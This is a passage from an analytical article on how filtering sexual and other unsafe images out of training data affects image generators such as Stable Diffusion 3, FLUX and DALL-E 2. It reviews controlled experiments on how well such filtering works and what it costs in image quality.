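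Some users suspected instead that Stability AI had deliberately damaged the finished weights to prevent sexual images. The company told 404 Media that it had fine-tuned earlier models to reduce unwanted behaviour, which makes the suspicion more plausible. Medium's model card also mentions safety measures during fine-tuning. Gandikota and colleagues had shown that strong editing of this kind can badly damage a model's ability to draw unrelated things. Still, there is no direct evidence that this happened to Medium. Finding out would require the weights from before and after any safety training, and the company hasn't released both.

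The filter is the best-supported explanation, but the evidence shows only that the filter existed and could have caused this kind of fault. It probably contributed to the failures in images of people lying down. The trouble with hands suggests a more general weakness, which a training problem explains at least as well as the model's size does.

### Did version 3.5 fix it?

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024 with a picture of a woman lying on grass. According to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024), the company said that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". The company doesn't give a cause in the passage PetaPixel quotes.

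The new Medium had about 2.5 billion parameters and a revised architecture as well as the rescaling. Stability AI again said it had filtered the training data, but did not give a threshold. If the filter was about as strict as before, a model can learn to draw people on grass despite it, and the original failure must have had another cause as well. If the company had quietly loosened the filter, which it had done openly for version 2.1, the improvement would support the users who blamed filtering for the failure.

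Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how much developers disclose, found no training code for version 3.5 Large and noted that its model card mostly covers how to run the model.

It's also unclear how much human figures improved. The picture in the announcement shows that version 3.5 could get this scene right at least once, but the company had good reason to choose a successful image. As with the earlier versions, nobody seems to have published a count of malformed bodies.

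Few people tried to repair Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Its main page on Hugging Face lists 70 add-ons and 8 fine-tuned models, although another page for the same model may list more. This may be partly because Stability AI first released the model under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and relaxed the terms about three weeks later.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 appears to be Stability AI's latest open Stable Diffusion model for general use. The company last updated its Hugging Face collection of image models in January 2025. Later additions to the collection include ControlNets for version 3.5 Large, which are add-ons that make the model's pictures follow a given outline or depth map.

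### What do Stability AI and Black Forest Labs allow now?

Besides filtering its training data, Stability AI now prohibits using its technology for sexually explicit content, under an acceptable-use policy revised in July 2025. The ban covers depictions of sexual acts in general, as well as abuse material, illegal pornography and nonconsensual images. According to the card for version 3 Medium, users must also follow the policy when they fine-tune the model. Anyone who followed Mostaque's 2022 advice and fine-tuned sexual content back into version 3 would therefore break the company's rules, though Stability AI can't enforce them on people's own computers.

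Black Forest Labs said nothing about filtering in the model card for its first open FLUX.1 models in August 2024. It disclosed more in 2025 with FLUX.1 Kontext, a model for editing pictures. The company said it had filtered several kinds of NSFW content from the initial training data, and had worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images from the data for later training. It then fine-tuned the model several times to suppress abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images. This account is clearer than the one Stability AI has given for version 3 or 3.5, and it describes the kind of safety training that users had suspected in Medium. But it doesn't give the filter's threshold or the share of pictures removed.

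Researchers who build on these models therefore have to choose their own filter settings. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) trained a faster version of FLUX.1-dev on LAION-Pop, a subset of LAION-5B, and dropped pictures with an NSFW score of 0.2 or more. The paper calls this threshold conservative, and it removed less than 10% of the pictures. This gives a rough idea of how much a low threshold removes from a collection chosen for quality, although version 2.0's threshold of 0.1 would have removed more.

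## What do controlled experiments show about the effect and cost of filtering?

Comparing Stable Diffusion's releases can't isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI changed other things at the same time. Researchers can isolate it by training the same network twice, once on a full set of images and once on the images left after filtering. If they keep the text encoder, the settings and the number of training steps the same, any difference between the two models must come from the filter or from chance. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

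Nobody seems to have done this at the scale of Stable Diffusion, but several groups have done it with smaller models.

### How did *No Safe Dose* test a filter?

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied only the share of unsafe pictures in the training data and the size of the dataset. The 7.94 million captioned pictures they started with came from three public datasets and were all made by other image generators, including FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a model that classifies pictures as safe or unsafe, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. Its nine categories of unsafe content include nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and self-harm.

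They made seven training sets from this collection and trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on each, for 100,000 steps of 256 pictures. Each finished model then made 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from "adversarial" prompts meant to draw out unsafe content. Many of the test prompts came from sites such as Civitai, so "adversarial" includes things that ordinary users ask for. LlavaGuard judged the results:

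| Training set | Pictures | Flagged in training | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 7.85 million | 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| Original | 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| Original with repeated unsafe pictures | 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| Original with more repeats | 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
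| Random sample | 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| Small random sample | 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Sample with all 96,000 unsafe pictures | 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

Filtering the original data reduced unsafe output by 4 percentage points, or about a fifth. The filtered model also had the lowest rate of unsafe output under three other classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, though the rates varied by classifier.

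Friedrich and colleagues say their model amplified unsafe content 17-fold, because 1.2% of its training pictures were unsafe but 20.6% of its output was. This is misleading, because the model trained without any flagged pictures still produced 16.6% unsafe output, and nine in ten prompts were chosen to elicit unsafe content. They also say filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts, but that figure compares the filtered model with one whose share of unsafe training pictures they had deliberately raised to 5%.

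The filter made no difference to how often safe prompts produced unsafe pictures. However, the test used only 1,000 safe prompts and each model produced only about ten unsafe pictures, so it could have missed a small effect. The result may also not apply to a model like version 1 of Stable Diffusion, which learned from web data to associate some innocent words with nudity.

### Could the difference be chance?

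Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered and the original model five times each, and generated the test pictures from every copy with five seeds. The filtered models' rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and the original models' from 20.6% to 22.9%. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But comparing just one filtered model with one original could have shown an effect anywhere from half a percentage point to more than 11 points, which is a reason to distrust studies that train each model only once.

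In both published grids of 25 results, the first row is identical to the first column, which looks like a copying error. Without that row and column, the average gap is 3.8 points, so the error would hardly matter.

### Does the number of unsafe pictures matter, or their share?

The original set and the last set in the table contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the last set is much smaller and led to much more unsafe output. The sample of 1 million pictures, 1.2% of them unsafe, did about as badly as the full collection with the same share. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the share of unsafe pictures matters rather than their number, as long as the set has at least about a million pictures.

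Every model trained on 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, so it went through the largest sets about 3 times and the million-picture sets about 26 times. A higher share of unsafe pictures therefore also meant more exposure to them. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% unsafe pictures. Its rate stayed between 18% and 19% despite the extra exposure. This supports their conclusion, although the check used only one seed, and the model may have had little left to learn by the halfway point.

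Verma and colleagues expressed their imitation thresholds as numbers of pictures. But the models they tested were all trained on LAION, where an artist with more pictures also has a larger share of the dataset, so their results can't show whether imitation depends on the number of pictures or the share.

Friedrich and colleagues summarized their results with a curve that levels off:

$$q=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

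Here $p$ is the percentage of training pictures that are unsafe and $q$ is the percentage of output that is unsafe. If the curve is right, unsafe training pictures can raise $q$ by at most 10.6 points, and half of that increase occurs by $p = 1.2\%$. A filter that caught 90% of the original unsafe pictures would leave $p = 0.12\%$, which adds 0.7 points, so catching the last tenth would help little. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven training sets have only four different values of $p$, so a good fit was almost guaranteed.

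### Which kinds of picture did the filter prevent?

Filtering reduced nudity the most, from 4.5% of all output with the original data to 2.7% with the filtered data. Other sexual content fell from 3.2% to 2.4%, so the two categories together fell by about a third. Hate and self-harm didn't fall. Pictures of weapons made up 37.5% of those removed, but removing them lowered the output of weapons by only 0.8 percentage points.

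Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but a scene can be hateful because of how it combines ordinary things.

They saw a similar pattern in 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Unsafe output rose by about 6 points a year while nudity stayed flat, as one would expect if developers filtered sexual images and little else. But this again compares releases, and the rise may be partly because newer models draw everything more convincingly.

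### Why did models trained on safe pictures still make unsafe ones?

The filtered model's 16.6% is a floor that this filter could not get below. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe pictures, and another is that the text encoder contributed something. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model several times to find out. All of these models learned only from pictures that had passed the filter named in the first column:

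| Filter and pictures | Text encoder | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, generated pictures | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| All four classifiers, generated pictures | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| LlavaGuard, real web photographs | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| LlavaGuard, generated pictures | CLIP | 14.7% |
| LlavaGuard, generated pictures | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

The four-classifier filter removed a picture if any classifier flagged it. It removed a further 14.7% of the data and lowered unsafe output by 3 points, whereas LlavaGuard alone had lowered it by 4 points by removing 1.2%. Part of the 3-point drop may be due to chance. When Friedrich and colleagues compared the two filters using 769,000 pictures for each, the stricter one was only 1.5 points better. The stricter filter therefore reduced unsafe output much less for each picture it removed. Stability AI made a similar tradeoff when it chose a threshold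 of 0.1 for version 2.0.

The model trained on real photographs had a rate of 23.1%, worse than any of the filtered models trained on generated pictures and worse than the unfiltered original. The researchers didn't train a model on unfiltered photographs for comparison, so this result doesn't show that filtering fails on photographs. It does show that the floor isn't limited to generated pictures, and that a developer who filters web photographs shouldn't expect a rate as low as 16.6%.

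Changing the text encoder could have a larger effect than filtering. Replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to be less sensitive to unsafe concepts, lowered the floor by 7 points, and replacing it with ordinary CLIP lowered it by about 2. The filter's effect was between 3.4 and 4.1 points with each of the three encoders. Some of version 2.0's reduction in sexual content could therefore have come from its new encoder, as MultiFusion's score had already suggested.

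Friedrich and colleagues think that most of the remaining unsafe output arises when the network combines things it learned from safe pictures. They reached this view mainly by ruling out alternatives. By majority vote, the other three classifiers flagged only 1% of the pictures in the filtered set, which seems too few to explain the remaining unsafe output. They also removed the average difference between the encoder's vectors for safe and unsafe prompts before generating pictures, but this didn't lower the rate of unsafe output.

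Classifier errors are harder to rule out. The four classifiers' rates for the filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, so the floor depends a good deal on which classifier is used. The 1% rate for safe prompts suggests few false alarms on ordinary pictures, but pictures of fully dressed people in suggestive poses could mislead a classifier much more often.

Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 test prompts 16 times each on a filtered model, and most of the prompts that gave unsafe pictures did so only occasionally. For 57% of the prompts every picture was safe, and for only 2% every picture was unsafe. The other 40% or so gave occasional unsafe pictures, so a user who keeps trying is much more likely to get one than the average rate implies.

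### Did harmless fine-tuning undo the filter?

Fine-tuning on safe images undid most of the effect of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures from a collection called Alchemist, all of which the four classifiers had labeled safe. The filtered model's rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points to 25.3%, and the original model's rose by 6 points to 26.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 4 points to 1.3.

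Friedrich and colleagues emphasize that the benefit persisted, since the filtered model was still 6.9 points better than the one with 9.6% unsafe pictures. But a developer deciding whether to filter an ordinary collection would care more about the 1.3 points.

They suspect the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe things. If so, people who adapt a filtered open model for landscapes or portraits could weaken its filter unintentionally. The community retrainings of Stable Diffusion used far more pictures, many of them explicit, so they probably weakened the filter more.

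### Did filtering make the pictures worse?

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss in performance from filtering. On COCO captions, the filtered model had an FID of 28.1 and the original model 27.9 (lower is better). CLIPScore was 0.261 with filtering and 0.260 without. ImageReward, which predicts people's preferences, was slightly worse with filtering (−1.226 instead of −1.191). None of these differences means much, because the model trained on only a million random pictures had a better FID than either, at 26.3.

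However, the filter in this comparison removed very little. Nudity and sexual content made up about 42% of the 96,000 flagged pictures, which is only 0.5% of the whole collection. The four-classifier filter removed 14.7%, so it would have been a much better test of whether filtering lowers quality, but Friedrich and colleagues don't report quality scores for that model.

The models were also weak, with an ImageReward of −1.2. Xu and colleagues measured −0.086 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions, though scores from different studies are only roughly comparable. A filter's damage to hands or poses would be hard to see in models that draw everything poorly. Other generators had also made the training pictures, so many of the awkward cases found on the web, such as medical photographs or old paintings of nudes, were probably rare even before filtering.

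Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which filters the training data for its own FLUX models and provided some of the computing power for the study. A finding that filtering has no drawbacks suits the company, but bias is less of a worry because the study also found that filtered models remain unsafe and that harmless fine-tuning weakens the filter's effect. The team has also offered its models and pictures to other researchers, who can repeat the measurements.

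### What happened when researchers removed children instead?

Stability AI chose to remove sexual content and keep images of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the opposite choice, removing images of children. They trained models with version 1's architecture on CC3M, which has 2.3 million web pictures of all kinds, and on LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million pictures that contain faces. For each collection, they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model from the same starting weights, with the pictures in the same order and the same random noise.

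The researchers first had to find the pictures of children. They tried more than 20 detectors, and the best caught 93.9% of the pictures of children in a hand-labelled sample from CC3M. It combined a model that used both picture and caption with a list of 556 keywords, and it flagged a picture even if the keyword was only part of a longer word, such as "brat" in "celebration". The sample's pictures without children all showed people, and the detector wrongly flagged 35% of them.

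As a result, the filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the collection showed children. It removed roughly three pictures without children for every picture of a child, and still missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. In LAION-Face, where it caught a smaller proportion of them, it missed more than 500,000.

In tests with a harmless stand-in for abuse images, the filtered models could still produce what the filter was meant to prevent, but needed a few more attempts. A little fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. Creţu and colleagues concluded that this kind of filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

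The researchers doubt that a perfect filter would work better for open models. To imitate one, they tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon released in November 2022, after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses, as requested. A cartoon cat is probably easier to learn than human anatomy, but the result shows that a model can combine a newly added concept with concepts from its original training.

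The strong verdict of "no protection" depends partly on the standard Creţu and colleagues use. They consider an open model secure only if adapting it takes about as much effort as training a new one, so a model with a filter that merely discourages casual users would not qualify.

### Which harmless pictures did the filter affect?

Creţu and colleagues first compared the models using CMMD, a broad quality measure similar to FID. Of eight comparisons, only two showed a significant change, both small declines in the models trained on CC3M. They then used every model to generate 50 pictures each of a "playground", a "woman" and a "mother", and paid people to rate them.

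| Prompt | Filtered CC3M model | Filtered LAION-Face model |
|---|---|---|
| "playground" | no significant change | much less likely to look like a playground |
| "woman" | no significant change | equally recognizable, but more often a painting or other stylized picture |
| "mother" | easier to recognize as a woman, and about 12 years older | about 9 years older, and more often stylized |

Raters' confidence in the LAION-Face model's pictures of playgrounds dropped by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Creţu and colleagues think this happened because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. CC3M also had pictures of empty playgrounds, which survived the filter. The "mothers" probably became older because the filter removed many pictures of mothers with young children, leaving a larger share of mothers with grown-up children.

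In their introduction, Creţu and colleagues mention trouble producing young women in response to both "woman" and "mother". Their detailed results support this only for "mother", because the change in age for "woman" wasn't significant in either collection.

To test whether false positives were to blame, they trained further models with filters that made fewer mistakes. On LAION-Face, the "mothers" were no longer significantly older and the "women" no longer more stylized, but the decline in playgrounds remained. On CC3M, the more accurate filter made playgrounds harder to generate and "mothers" more stylized, although the cruder filter had done neither. Some of these changes may be chance, since there is no obvious reason a better filter would do more damage, each filtered model was trained only once, and Friedrich and colleagues' repeated runs show that a single run can be quite misleading.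 The decline in playgrounds on LAION-Face is more convincing because it was large and appeared with both filters.

### How did OpenAI's filter affect pictures of women?

OpenAI had reported a similar side effect in 2022, after filtering sexual and violent images out of DALL-E 2's training data. To check the filter, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the filtered copy produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

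A possible reason is that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggested that the web shows women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might be biased.

The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures didn't break OpenAI's rules. The company had accepted this for the same reason that Mostaque later gave, that teaching a model something new is easier than making it forget. But unlike Stability AI, it tried to correct the imbalance before release. It trained a small classifier to estimate whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining picture the weight

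$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a portrait of a woman an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the portrait's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and it affects training as much as four pictures with a weight of 1. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its behaviour came much closer to the unfiltered model's. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of the original.

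Weighting can correct how often a model draws women, but it can't help if the filter has removed every picture of something, such as people lying on grass. OpenAI didn't publish counts for the "a ceo" test, so the size of the effect on generated pictures is unknown.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexual images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. Stability AI had also loosened its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but OpenAI took less risk because DALL-E 3 runs on OpenAI's own servers.

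### What if a model never sees any art?

A more extreme way to filter out artists' styles is to remove all art instead of individual artists' work. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model with Stable Diffusion 1.4's architecture on about 9 million photographs. They had removed pictures with art-related captions or a strong similarity to art terms, though about 0.7% of the remaining pictures still showed some artwork, such as a sculpture or a logo. They also replaced CLIP with BERT, a text encoder trained without pictures, so it couldn't supply a style by itself.

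Ren and colleagues then trained a LoRA on the new model for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist. People judged the results closer to the artist's style than pictures version 1.4 had made from the artist's name alone 76.2% of the time. This comparison favours the new model, because only it had just been trained on the artist's paintings. When the researchers also gave version 1.4 a LoRA and used both models to restyle existing pictures, the two performed about equally well.

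The study suggests that a few dozen paintings can restore a missing style even if the base model has hardly seen a painting. It doesn't measure how much removing art harms a model, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 also trained on far more pictures and for about 13 times as many processor hours.

### Why did one study find no cost and another find several?

Friedrich and colleagues report no measurable loss of quality, while Creţu and colleagues warn that filtering makes a model less general. Their results conflict much less than their conclusions:

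| Filter | Share of data removed | Broad quality scores | Tests of particular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues, LlavaGuard | 1.2% | no clear change | none |
| Friedrich and colleagues, four classifiers | a further 14.7% | not reported | none |
| Creţu and colleagues, children | 27% | significant change in 2 of 8 comparisons | playgrounds, women and mothers changed |
| OpenAI, sexual and violent images | about 5% | not reported | fewer women |

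The two studies mostly agree on broad scores. Creţu and colleagues removed a share of their data more than 20 times as large as Friedrich and colleagues did, and CMMD still didn't change on LAION-Face. Creţu and colleagues found the damage by prompting for subjects that often appear alongside children. Friedrich and colleagues didn't run an equivalent test, such as prompting for swimmers, breastfeeding mothers or people asleep.

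A broad score can hide the loss of one subject, as with FID and portraits. Suppose that 1 in 200 test captions mentions a playground, and that a filtered model's CLIPScore on those captions falls from 0.26 to 0.15. Its overall average would drop by less than 0.001, which is small next to the differences of up to 0.005 among the seven models in *No Safe Dose*. The finding of no measurable harm is therefore best read as showing that removing about 1% of the data did no general damage.

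The share of data removed doesn't reliably predict the damage either. In a separate step, OpenAI removed near-duplicate pictures that made up almost a quarter of its data, and people slightly preferred the resulting model. It matters more whether enough other pictures of the same subject remain. A filter removed over a quarter of CC3M, but the remaining pictures of empty playgrounds may have been enough to preserve that subject.

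Version 2.0's filter was more like OpenAI's and Creţu and colleagues' filters than LlavaGuard's, because all three removed many harmless pictures in order to miss fewer unwanted ones. *No Safe Dose* is therefore not good evidence that version 2.0's filter did no harm. The experiments make it likely that the filter worsened the model's pictures of some subjects that often appear with bare skin, but they can't show by how much, because none of them used LAION's classifier or a threshold of 0.1.
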